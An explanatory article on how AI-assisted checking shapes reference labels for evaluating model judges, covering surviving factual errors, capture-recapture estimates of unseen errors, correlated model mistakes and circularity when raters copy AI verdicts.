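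MedExpert's labels seem to contain both missed errors and false alarms, but neither check gives a reliable rate. Cecil and Freedman looked only at sections where GPT-5 disagreed with the dataset, and Huang, Dai and colleagues looked only at sentences with an error label. Both groups of reviewers also saw AI output before giving their final verdicts. The five clinicians saw the votes and reasoning of six language models, which could have led them to remove correct error labels as well as wrong ones.

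### What expertise adds to published evidence

Huang, Dai and colleagues also tested how many of the 86 confirmed errors a model judge could find by checking published sources. Their best search program picked passages from a collection of 30.3 million, taken from medical papers and textbooks, and GPT-5.4 judged whether the passages refuted each claim. The system caught only 22 of the 86 errors, compared with 81% of the false claims in SciFact, a dataset of claims from research abstracts.

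When the researchers also counted claims with missing or conflicting evidence as errors, recall rose to 56%, but more than half of the flags were then false alarms. Replacing the collection with Google results lowered recall to 15–17%, and letting GPT-5.4 reason longer did not raise it.

Physicians are useful as graders partly because published evidence often does not match a claim directly. An answer may give an adult dose in milligrams, while the source gives milligrams per kilogram of body weight. To judge whether older patients need less of a drug, a reader may have to combine one passage about how ageing affects the liver with another about how liver function affects dosage. A clinician can often make these connections from training.

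Clinical experience can also fill a gap in the sources. One answer in Cecil and Freedman's dataset said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause lasting fatigue and dizziness. A fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found no mention of these effects and concluded that the chatbot had made them up. A general practitioner accepted them as a possible complication. Treating a lack of evidence as a sign of error is risky when a complication is uncommon.

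But a physician's memory can conflict with the evidence. Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200 to 300% of the standard calorie intake. The fact-checker found guidance from a children's hospital that many teenagers with the disease need 30 to 50% more than their peers. The general practitioner thought many children do need two to three times the standard intake. Both labelled the section a major error because it also contained other mistakes, so their labels agree despite their disagreement about calories.

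The first-pass results suggest that looking things up may matter more than medical training for catching errors. Of the errors labelled by the general practitioners, the medical professionals caught 12%, the students 22% and the AI researchers 37%. Only the students and AI researchers had to find a source. However, the groups judged different sections, which were not randomly assigned, so differences in the material could explain some or all of the gap.

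## Factual errors that survive assisted checking

Search tools, critiques, audits and expert panels all leave some errors in the labels. The remedy depends on which step of the check failed, since a better search won't help if nobody questioned the claim.

### Where a check goes wrong

The table uses the penicillin answer, which names the wrong hospital, to show how errors can survive.

| Failure | How it could happen |
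|---|---|
| Nobody singles out the claim | The rater looks up the date and the prize but not the hospital |
| The search misses the decisive source | Every page the rater opens describes the discovery without naming the hospital |
| The source is wrong, or the rater misreads it | A website repeats the mistake about Guy's |
| The assistant argues well for a false verdict | The assistant explains why Fleming was at Guy's and cites a page that does not say so |
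| The error is an omission or a false link | Each statement is true, but the answer credits the Nobel Prize with starting mass production |

Some errors survive because raters read them without marking them. When Cecil and Freedman re-checked MedExpert, they found an answer that wrongly said the non-stress test, which records a baby's heartbeat before birth, monitors the mother's health. The clinicians who first labelled the answer hadn't marked this error. It is unlikely to hurt anyone, so they may have noticed it and let it pass, but the labels don't show whether they did or simply missed it.

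A failed search can let an error through or cause a false alarm, depending on the default verdict. When Huang and colleagues ran SAFE on the *DeepFact* test set, it accepted only 41% of the sentences whose audited label was "supported". SAFE checks claims against short search extracts, while the evidence for a technical sentence is often spread across a whole paper, and checkers of this kind often return "unsupported" when they find nothing. The FActScore rater who never opened the page on the newspaper *Românul* made the same mistake. NewsBench's raters had the opposite default and called a claim false only on clear contrary evidence, so a rater who missed the decisive page would pass a false claim.

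GPT-Researcher, another tool in the *DeepFact* comparison, accepted 98.9% of the supported sentences, but a third of the sentences it accepted were unsupported, because it tended to treat a page on the same topic as support. People also misread short, clear sources. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee in 2016. The dataset originally labeled the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with this text. An accurate quotation can also come from an unreliable source, as when GopherCite quoted Red Bull's slogan as evidence that the drink gives you wings.

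*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (2025) describes a test in which a language model caught two of about 60 wrong entries. The researchers copied facts from published studies into a table, planted errors in it, and asked the model to check it. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of seven wrong study objectives. The researchers also swapped columns and rows, which put 40 entries in the wrong place, and the model marked them all as correct and gave page numbers. When they pasted in four random pieces of text, the model flagged one as unrelated to the study and approved the other three, with invented page references for two of them. A page number makes a wrong verdict look well supported, and a rater can detect the error only by opening the page.

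Omissions survive when the procedure has no place to record them. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators judged each section's correctness, certainty, risk and urgency, but not whether it left something out. Claim-by-claim checks don't record omissions either, as with the incomplete biography of Mary I. False links between facts can also survive, because a rater can find good sources for both halves of a reversed causal claim. In a pilot study of real research reports, Huang and colleagues found that models reversed cause and effect, dropped qualifications and stretched findings to other fields.

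Audits can only catch errors that someone disputes, so they miss cases like the 11.2% of *DeepFact*'s hidden claims on which the expert and the first AI checker were both wrong.

### Two audits of finished datasets

Researchers have also looked for surviving errors in datasets that others use to test model judges. Nahum and colleagues took 160 items from each of four datasets in which people had labelled whether a text agrees with its source. Four language models, each with four prompts, labelled the items again, and the researchers averaged the models' probabilities to get one verdict per item. Two of the researchers then re-labelled every item whose original label differed from this verdict. They worked separately, without seeing either label, and then discussed the items on which they disagreed.

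| Dataset | Type of text | Labels the models disputed | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | Claims to verify | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

These percentages amount to about 182 disputed labels, of which about 84 were wrong, so the models were right in slightly under half of the disputes. They were right in more than two-thirds of the disputes where their confidence exceeded 95%, so a project with little money could start with those.

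The two researchers agreed on 76% of items before discussing them and 93% afterwards, so some cases were hard even for people who knew the task well. They did not re-check the other 458 or so labels, which the models had agreed with. Any error that both the original rater and the models missed would still count as correct, so the shares in the last column are probably too low.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited a broader collection of 1,749 statements from 14 datasets, each paired with a document that should support it. They had already used a language model to remove statements that were too vague to verify. Their search for wrong labels had three steps:

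1. Four language models judged each statement and explained their reasoning. For 40% of the statements, at least one model disagreed with the original label.
2. Another model graded the dissenting explanations for completeness, logic and faithfulness. Only 344 statements had an explanation that passed all three tests.
3. Two of the researchers read each of these statements with the model's explanation, and recorded whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about the case was debatable.

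They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the collection). Another 159 statements (9.1%) were ambiguous, and in the remaining 68 cases the model was wrong. The model's most common mistakes were overlooking a detail of the statement (47%) and misreading the evidence (37%).

Unlike Nahum and colleagues, these reviewers saw the AI's argument before deciding, and it may have persuaded them in some cases. They did not read 1,405 statements, including several hundred that a model had disputed with an explanation that failed the second step. Seo and colleagues report few problems among such statements in preliminary experiments, but they warn against applying their percentages to the full datasets.

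Wrong labels include supported statements marked "unsupported" as well as missed errors. Based on the counts before and after the corrections, at least about 70 of the 117 labels changed from "unsupported" to "supported", as in the Clinton example. At most about 47 were unsupported statements that the original raters had missed. An audit that reports only the share of wrong labels doesn't separate these two kinds, although only missed errors make a careful judge's correct flags look like false alarms.

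### Missed errors and differences in strictness

The 159 ambiguous statements outnumber the wrong labels, and more careful checking would not settle many of them. In one case, the verdict depended on whether "Red Devils" and "United" meant the same football club. Both are names for Manchester United, but a rater who didn't know this, or who used only the document, could reasonably call the statement unsupported.

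Differences in strictness also explain most of the disagreement in NewsBench, where experts' agreement on whether claims were true was only 0.39. Wilde and colleagues had asked the experts to record their reasons, which let them trace the disagreement to different thresholds for calling a claim false. Specialists on the same project reached 0.83 when sorting cited sources into types such as scholarly or journalistic, a task with less room for interpretation.

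In other cases, the specialists had missed an error, such as the claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained. The senior fact-checkers upheld or found defensible 60% of the disputed flags. That figure includes both kinds of case, so the specialists had missed an error in at most 60% of the disputes. Counting the flags that the specialists had agreed with, about 85% of all the judge's flags were correct or defensible.

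To find out whether a rater missed an error or knowingly accepted it, project staff can show the rater the evidence against the claim and ask for a new verdict with a reason. A reply such as "I didn't know that some restrictions were still in force" means the rater missed the error. A rater who writes "I knew, but the claim is close enough" is applying a looser standard, and a clearer rule would help more than another search.

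### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A dataset's unseen errors can't be counted directly, but two independent searches give an estimate. Suppose that a rater finds 40 errors in a set of answers and an assistant finds 60, and that 30 of these are the same. The assistant has found 30 of the rater's 40 errors, or 75%. If the rater's errors are no easier for the assistant than any others, then the assistant has found 75% of all the errors, and its 60 finds imply a total of 80:

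estimated total = 40 × 60 / 30 = 80

Together, the rater and the assistant have found 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 different errors, so about 10 remain unseen.

Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) reports that software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults their inspections had missed.

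The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that a human evaluator found four errors in how cancer studies presented their results, and that GPT-5 found one of these and three others. The formula gives a total of 4 × 4 / 1 = 16. If two of GPT-5's four finds had matched the human's, the total would have been 8. Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, gives 11.5 and avoids dividing by zero when nothing overlaps. The change makes little difference with larger counts, and in the first example Chapman's version gives 79.7.

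False alarms make the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the same problem in ecology, where mistakes in genetic identification create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again. If 10 of the assistant's 60 finds were not real errors, and the rater had flagged none of those 10, the correct estimate would be 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67, not 80. The estimate is also too high if nobody notices that two differently worded comments describe one error. Someone therefore has to check which finds are real and match those that describe the same error before counting them.

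The two searches must also be separate. Suppose the rater sees the assistant's list first, accepts 55 of its 60 errors and adds 10 new ones. Together they have again found 70 different errors, but the formula now gives 65 × 60 / 55, or about 71, which suggests only one remains. The large overlap comes from the rater reading the list, so it doesn't show that the search was thorough. Anyone who wants to use this estimate needs to store the errors the rater found before seeing any help.

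Experience with software inspections suggests that capture-recapture estimates of the number of errors are usually too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to the method's assumptions, which inspections do not fully meet. Assisted checking involves only two checkers, the rater and the assistant, and *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimation was then substantial.

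### Why shared blind spots hide errors

The main reason for the low estimates is that some errors are hard for everyone. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If the first misses a share p₁ of the errors, the second misses a share p₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, then:

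share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independence predicts, and the second is the effect of shared blind spots. Suppose that there are really 100 errors in the example. The rater then misses 60% of them and the assistant 40%. If ρ is 0.25, both miss 0.24 + 0.06, or 30%. That leaves 70 errors that at least one of them found, which is exactly what the project observed. Other totals fit the same finds too:

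| Correlation between misses | Total errors | Unseen errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.16 | 90 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 30 |
| 0.39 | 130 | 60 |

In every row, the rater finds 40 errors, the assistant finds 60, and 30 are the same, so these counts alone are not enough to tell which row is right. Compared with no correlation, a modest correlation of 0.25 between the rater's and the assistant's detections triples the number of errors that both miss.

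Correlations of this size are common between language models. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average of 0.25 when pairs of models gave written verdicts on false claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average of 0.39 among nine model judges from seven developers, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The study converts this correlation φ into the number of independent votes that k judges are worth:

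effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time. These results are a reason to doubt the labels that Nahum and colleagues left unchecked because the models agreed with them. However, Kohli's test took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, and in about half of the mistakes that all nine judges shared, they marked a contradiction where most people did not. Some of these mistakes may therefore reflect a stricter standard for what counts as a contradiction.

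Models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Replacing an old assistant with a better one may therefore leave fewer errors, but other good models could also miss a larger share of those that remain.

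Using a model from another developer as the checker gives limited help. Gorbett and colleagues tested classifiers that read a model's internal activations to tell whether the model treats a claim as true. Pairing different model families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each checker's accuracy also mattered, and it varied widely.

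An error that many models share is not necessarily shared by all of them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. A reviewer who reads every dissenting answer therefore has a chance to recognise a lone correct answer that a vote would discard.

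These figures are for pairs of models, and a person and a model may miss fewer of the same errors. In the cancer study, the models tended to list the same limitations of a paper, while the experts named different ones. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts found errors in about 173 sections that GPT-5 had passed. But no study here measures the correlation between an unaided rater's misses and an assistant's, which the table requires.

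Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check for shared errors that requires no reference labels. The tester gives two models a claim and its opposite in separate prompts, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. In the paper's example, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true one. The test detects those six shared errors but misses the other four, because a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one is consistent. The test therefore gives a minimum number of shared errors, which can be close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves.

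Planting errors shows more directly which ones every checker misses. In Cecil and Freedman's study, GPT-4.1 wrote 140 answers that were meant to contain errors. The annotators and GPT-5 all missed the expected error in 35 sections. If each answer contained one such error, they all missed about a quarter of them. The real share could be lower, because GPT-4.1 may sometimes have failed to write anything false.

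## How AI help can tilt the labels towards AI judges

Suppose a rater accepts the claim that Fleming discovered penicillin at Guy's Hospital, then sees that a model judge marked it false and changes the label, correcting a mistake. The judge also marked false the true claim that Fleming shared the 1945 prize with Howard Florey, and the rater changes that label too, copying the judge's error. Both changes bring the labels closer to the judge's verdicts, so a tester who later validates the judge against these labels sees high agreement and can't tell how much of it comes from corrections and how much from copied errors.

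Researchers call this problem circularity, because the judge is scored against labels that its own verdicts helped shape. It can distort a comparison between judges even when the labels have improved overall, because a judge whose verdicts the raters never saw doesn't get the same advantage.

### Raters who saw GPT-4o's labels

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared labels that raters made with and without an AI judge's help. TREC is a long-running series of evaluations for which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology provides trained raters. In the 2024 RAG track, 45 submitted systems searched a collection of web passages and wrote answers with citations. The raters read each sentence with the first passage it cited and decided whether the passage supported it fully, partially or not at all. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the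 same pairs.

On 22 topics, the raters worked from scratch and produced 6,742 labels. On 14 other topics, they also saw GPT-4o's label, without an explanation, and produced 4,165 labels. Their labels exactly matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% of the time when they saw its label. Corrected for chance using the published label counts, agreement (kappa) was about 0.33 from scratch and 0.57 when they saw the label.

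The same counts show where agreement rose.

| GPT-4o's label | Raters agreed, label hidden | Raters agreed, label shown |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |
| All labels | 56% | 72% |

No topic had both kinds of label, so some of the rise could come from easier topics. Very little of it is explained by GPT-4o choosing "partial support", the label that raters disputed most, slightly less often on the second set (32% of pairs, compared with 36%). If raters had agreed with each of GPT-4o's labels as often as they did on the first 22 topics, overall agreement on the other 14 would have been only 57%. The second set may still have been easier in ways that the label counts don't show.

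The change barely showed in how the labels ranked the 45 systems. In both conditions, the rankings from human labels and GPT-4o's labels were close, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79 (1 means an identical order). The next year's evaluation did not repeat the comparison. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes only separate labelling by people and by a newer AI judge.

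### A second reader for 537 disagreements

Thakur and colleagues then drew about 15 disagreements at random from each topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch.

| The second reader's label matched | Disagreements with label hidden | Disagreements with label shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| The original rater | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

The second reader sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original rater in both conditions. Some of the raters' mistakes were oversights. One rater marked a sentence as unsupported even though it repeated the passage's statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. Another marked a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles as fully supported, although the cited passage did not support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that raters sometimes relied on what they already knew. GPT-4o made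 different mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a sentence or marking a sentence as partially supported when the passage only shared its theme.

This is evidence that GPT-4o's labels could have helped the raters, but it comes from one person, who may have been more lenient than the original raters. The second reader labelled half of the disputed sentences fully supported, while the original raters had labelled 47% of them unsupported. The check also covered only disagreements, so if a rater copied a wrong label from GPT-4o, the second reader never saw the case.

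### How much copying would explain the rise

A simple model gives the amount of copying needed to produce the higher agreement. Suppose raters adopt the judge's label without checking it on a share *r* of the items, and judge the rest as if they had never seen it. If their unaided agreement with the judge is *a*, then:

agreement = r + (1 − r)a

With 56% agreement unaided and 72% with the labels on display:

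r = (0.72 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.36

If copying were the only cause, the raters would have copied about 36% of the labels. But corrections alone could produce the same rise. Unaided raters disagreed with GPT-4o on 44% of items, and the second reader's verdicts suggest that GPT-4o was right on about half of these, or 22% of all items. If raters who saw the labels had switched to GPT-4o's label on 71% of the items in that 22%, and on no others, agreement would also have reached 72%.

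If raters copy GPT-4o whether or not it is right, they remove the disputes where it is right and those where it is wrong at the same rate, so the second reader should still side with it in about 51% of the remaining disagreements. If raters switch only when GPT-4o is right, they remove only the disputes where it is right, so that share should fall to about 23%. The actual figure was 52%, which points towards copying.

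Yet the raters did not always adopt GPT-4o's label. When GPT-4o chose "full support", they chose "no support" in 13% of cases whether or not they could see its label. They chose "partial support" in 21% of cases without the label and 11% with it. They seem to have kept their own judgement when the label flatly contradicted it and deferred to GPT-4o when the choice was between neighbouring labels. Some of these borderline cases may have two defensible answers, so deferring need not make the labels less accurate, but it still makes them more like GPT-4o's.

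These calculations are inconclusive because they compare different topics and treat one reader's verdicts as the truth. So 36% is only a rough estimate of what copying would have to explain.

The model also shows what happens to other judges. If a second judge agrees with unaided raters on a share *b* of items and with the first judge on a share *s*, then its agreement with the assisted labels is:

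agreement = r × s + (1 − r)b

Suppose three AI judges each agree with unaided raters on 70% of items, and the first judge then assists the raters, who copy 36% of its labels. The first judge's agreement with the raters rises to 81%. A similar judge that matches the first on 85% of items rises to 75%, while an unrelated one that matches it on 60% falls to 66%. The similar judge therefore ends up 9 points ahead of the unrelated one, although they started level. Real models can also resemble each other in their labels. On the disagreements where raters had worked from scratch, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a kappa of 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the original raters.

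### The same texts with and without suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had people label the same texts in every condition, which avoided the problem of different topics. The experiment had 410 annotators. In the main part, they read 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic, and marked which of 20 themes each excerpt contained. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

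Some groups had no help. Others saw suggestions from GPT-4 as plain text, as text that identified the source as AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. Another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers then treated the human labels as correct and scored each model against them with F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model tested | F1 against unaided labels | F1 against labels made with its own suggestions |
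|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.79 |

Neither model had changed. The majority vote included 40% of GPT-4's suggestions without help and 81 to 87% with help, depending on the format. The majority therefore accepted roughly 70 to 80% of the suggestions it would otherwise have left out. Identifying the suggestions as AI-written did not prevent this.

Majority voting offers little protection against a doubtful suggestion that everyone sees. If each of five people has a 60% chance of accepting it, at least three will accept it 68% of the time. Shared suggestions also make agreement between people a misleading sign of reliable labels. In the condition with highlighted options, the share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8% to 38%.

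The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Annotators found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data when they worked unaided, and 19 when they had text suggestions from GPT-4.

However, these labels can't be checked against a correct answer, because whether an excerpt is about "trust and rapport" is partly a matter of interpretation. The annotators had agreed only weakly to moderately in an earlier test. The experiment therefore shows that suggestions pulled the labels towards the model's, but not whether the labels got better or worse. The annotators were also crowd workers. A specialist checking a date can look up the answer and may be harder to sway. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests with experts.

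### The case against letting judges shape the labels

Researchers who evaluate search engines have worked out the circularity argument in the most detail. They traditionally paid people to decide which documents were relevant to a query, and now often use language models instead. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a dozen ways this can give invalid results, and demonstrates one with data from the same TREC evaluation.

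The demonstration used Umbrela, a model that judges relevance, and the 60 best submitted search systems. Umbrela and human raters ranked these systems similarly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.84, which means they disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used Umbrela's relevance grades to reorder every system's results, as a developer might do by building the judge into a search engine. The reordered results also scored better on the human labels, so a developer would have had a good reason to do this.

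But Umbrela could no longer evaluate these systems properly. The proportion of disputed pairs rose to 18%, and tau fell to 0.63, or 0.44 among the top 20. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by Umbrela's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human labels.

In this case, the judge influenced the systems under test, whereas with assisted labels it influences the reference. Either way, both sides of the comparison share the judge's mistakes, so the comparison doesn't reveal them. Dietz and colleagues also cite a warning by the search researcher Ian Soboroff that a model that writes the reference data limits how high measured performance can go. If a better judge corrects one of the assistant's mistakes, it disagrees with the label, and the tester counts the correction as an error.

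Dietz and colleagues argue that human review, the usual safeguard, can turn into a "rubber stamp". They cite experiments in which people who saw a model's answer before judging for themselves conformed to it even when it was demonstrably wrong. They also expect tired raters to approve more labels with less checking. They suggest measuring the effect by comparing reviewed labels with fully manual ones, a comparison that Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made.

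Keeping the finished labels secret may not help either, because if raters have followed a model's habits, another model may be able to predict the labels without seeing them. Dietz and colleagues call such labels "predictable secrets" and propose testing for them by asking a model to guess the hidden labels.

### The reply that assisted labels may be truer

One argument for assisted labels is that unaided raters overlook things, and their labels then favour judges with the same oversights. Correcting unaided labels helped raise GPT-5's measured precision from 2% to 90% in Cecil and Freedman's medical study. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) accepts that people who verify AI proposals under time pressure tend to approve them, but also that people who label without support leave many mistakes in the data.

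Sometimes the model detects something that people missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what short texts reveal about their writers, gives the example of an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" Annotators working through more than 10,000 texts had not marked it as a sign that the writer was vegetarian, but the model had. An expert who reviewed the disagreements agreed with the model's label.

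The strongest evidence for the reply comes from tests where someone knows the right answer independently of the assistant. One example is the hidden claims in *DeepFact*, which the experts judged much more accurately after the audits. Their decisions in the first audit also show more directly than the TREC figures whether they were correcting errors or copying the AI checker. The experts switched on 32 of the 40 claims (80%) where they were wrong and the checker was right, but on only 4 of the 23 (17%) where they were right and the checker was wrong. Raters who copied regardless of the evidence would have switched equally often in both cases.

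Part of the difference may be that the checker had given reasons and sources, while the TREC raters saw only a label. An expert can test an argument, but it can also mislead them, and quoted evidence shown without a verdict may be less likely to do so. Growing suspicion could also explain part of the *DeepFact* result, because most of the hidden claims were false.

AI-assisted labels can be more accurate than unaided ones and still be unfair to some judges. Suppose judge A is wrong on 100 of 1,000 claims and judge B is wrong on 80. Without help, raters mislabel 100 of the claims, and their mistakes are unrelated to either judge's. With AI help, they mislabel only 50, but they copied all 50 mistakes from judge A. Judge B's mistakes are unrelated to these 50 as well.

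| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Agreement with unaided labels (90% correct) | 82.0% | 83.6% |
| Agreement with assisted labels (95% correct) | 95.0% | 87.8% |

The unaided labels understate both judges' accuracy but rank them correctly. Although the assisted labels are more accurate, they rank the judges in the wrong order. AI help can therefore make labels more accurate without making them fairer to the judges, since fairness depends on whether the remaining mistakes come from the raters or from the AI that helped them.

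Scoring judges only on the labels that raters changed excludes copied labels, but it tilts the test against judges that resemble the one the raters corrected. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, reports such a comparison. Twenty annotators had reviewed scores from an earlier judge based on Claude Opus 4.5. On the 132 scores they corrected, GLM-4.7, a model from a different family, agreed with the annotators more than Claude did. This comparison put Claude at a disadvantage because it included only cases in which the annotators thought the earlier Claude judge was wrong.

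### DeepFact's checker and the benchmark it leads

Huang and colleagues built both the *DeepFact* benchmark and DeepFact-Eval, the AI checker that scores highest on it. DeepFact-Eval was also the challenger in the last two audits. The final test treats sentences as either supported or unsupported.

| Checker | Part in revising the labels | Accuracy on the 621 test sentences |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | Challenger, round 3 | 87.2% |
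| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | Challenger, round 2 | 83.4% |
| DeepFact-Eval with Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 81.5% |
| DeepFact-Eval with Qwen3-32B | None | 72.5% |
| GPT-Researcher with GPT-4.1 | None | 69.1% |
| SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | Challenger, round 1 | 68.8% |
| SAFE with GPT-4.1 | None | 55.9% |

The audits changed the standard considerably. In round 2, experts had to review 247 of the 621 labels, which implies that DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 matched only about 60% of them. It matches 83.4% of the final labels. Part of the increase comes from simpler scoring, which merges "inconclusive" and "contradictory", and part from genuine corrections, as the hidden claims show.

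The researchers did not run the same audit for GPT-Researcher and SAFE. They audit labels only when a checker does better on the hidden claims than the current benchmark. None of the other checkers outperformed DeepFact-Eval on those claims, so the researchers scored them against the existing labels. If GPT-Researcher was right about a sentence that the experts and DeepFact-Eval had both misjudged, nobody reviewed the disagreement.

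Several results still suggest that the checker's lead is mostly real. Taking part in an audit did not guarantee a high score, since SmolAgents took part and only matched GPT-Researcher. The Gemini version of DeepFact-Eval was not used in the audits, yet it scored within two points of the GPT-4.1 version. It follows the same search procedure, so it may find the same pages and repeat some of the same mistakes, but raters could not have copied its verdicts. The checker also led on the hidden claims, whose answers the researchers had fixed in advance.

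Wrong labels are less likely to explain a large lead. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 is 14.3 points ahead of GPT-Researcher, or about 89 sentences. Correcting a label that wrongly favours DeepFact-Eval would take one sentence from its score and could add one to GPT-Researcher's, so it would take at least 45 such labels to erase the lead. If the whole test set has the same error rate as the hidden claims after the last audit, about 56 of its labels are wrong. Four-fifths of those would have to favour DeepFact-Eval over GPT-Researcher, which is possible but unlikely. Only six such labels would erase the lead over the Gemini version.

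Tests on other datasets provide weaker support than their headline figures suggest. Huang and colleagues estimate that allowing for faulty labels raises the checker's accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7% on SciFact, and from 82% to 93% on Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims from AI answers to general questions. But they reviewed only the labels that the checker had disputed, which left 164 of the 200 Factcheck-Bench labels unexamined. This review could raise the accuracy estimate but not lower it, because it couldn't find cases where the checker had agreed with a faulty label.

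Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could fit the benchmark to the reasoning style or search habits of its challengers and auditors. This risk will grow if AI auditors take over most of the updates, as the researchers plan. In their trials, an AI auditor that compared its verdicts with another checker's was more accurate on the hidden claims than that checker alone. But an auditor that shares a challenger's habits could approve the same mistakes. About 31 labels in this test set could change before the 5% threshold brings the human experts back, and only six labels separate the GPT-4.1 and Gemini versions.

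## Designing a fairer test of a model judge

A test unfairly favors a model judge when raters see the judge's verdicts before deciding, or when reviewers check only the labels that differ from those verdicts. Testers can limit both problems, but every safeguard either takes extra rater time or removes some of the help that makes assisted labels more accurate.

### A first label without help

The simplest safeguard is to have raters save a label before they see any AI help. A rater might accept the claim that Fleming discovered penicillin at Guy's Hospital, save that label, then change it after reading a page that places the discovery at St Mary's. If the project stores both labels, the tester can score the judge against each set and see how much the help changed the judge's score.

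This requires a complete unaided pass, which took about two-thirds of the experts' time in *DeepFact*. The AI output can still influence the second label.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, collects human judgments in two separate stages. Annotators first labelled conversations using only the guidelines. They later returned to the cases where they disagreed with the model judge, read its label and reasons, and marked whether its label was acceptable. They accepted many of the labels they had originally disagreed with. The paper takes its main agreement figures from the first stage and uses the second only to describe ambiguous cases.

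Blind labels are comparable only if everyone reads the same text. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a second annotator relabelled 98 model outputs without seeing the labels from the first annotator or an automatic classifier. Agreement between the two annotators (kappa) was 0.74, but the first had seen long outputs cut off at 2,400 characters. On the 62 outputs where both had read the same text, they agreed on 61, and kappa was 0.97.

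### Evidence from an unrelated assistant

Showing raters quotations without a verdict leaves the decision to them. Jain and colleagues found that this did no detectable harm when the checker was wrong. But raters also lose the checker's correct verdicts, which is a serious drawback when the checker is usually right.

Quotations can still bias the labels, since the assistant selects which pages the rater reads. A judge that runs the same searches may find the same misleading page, so testers have good reason to use an assistant unrelated to any judge under test.

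Medical researchers follow a similar rule. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to evaluate a medical test when no perfect reference exists. One is to combine several imperfect tests into a reference. Leaving the new test out of the combination avoids incorporation bias, which arises when the reference includes the result of the test being evaluated.

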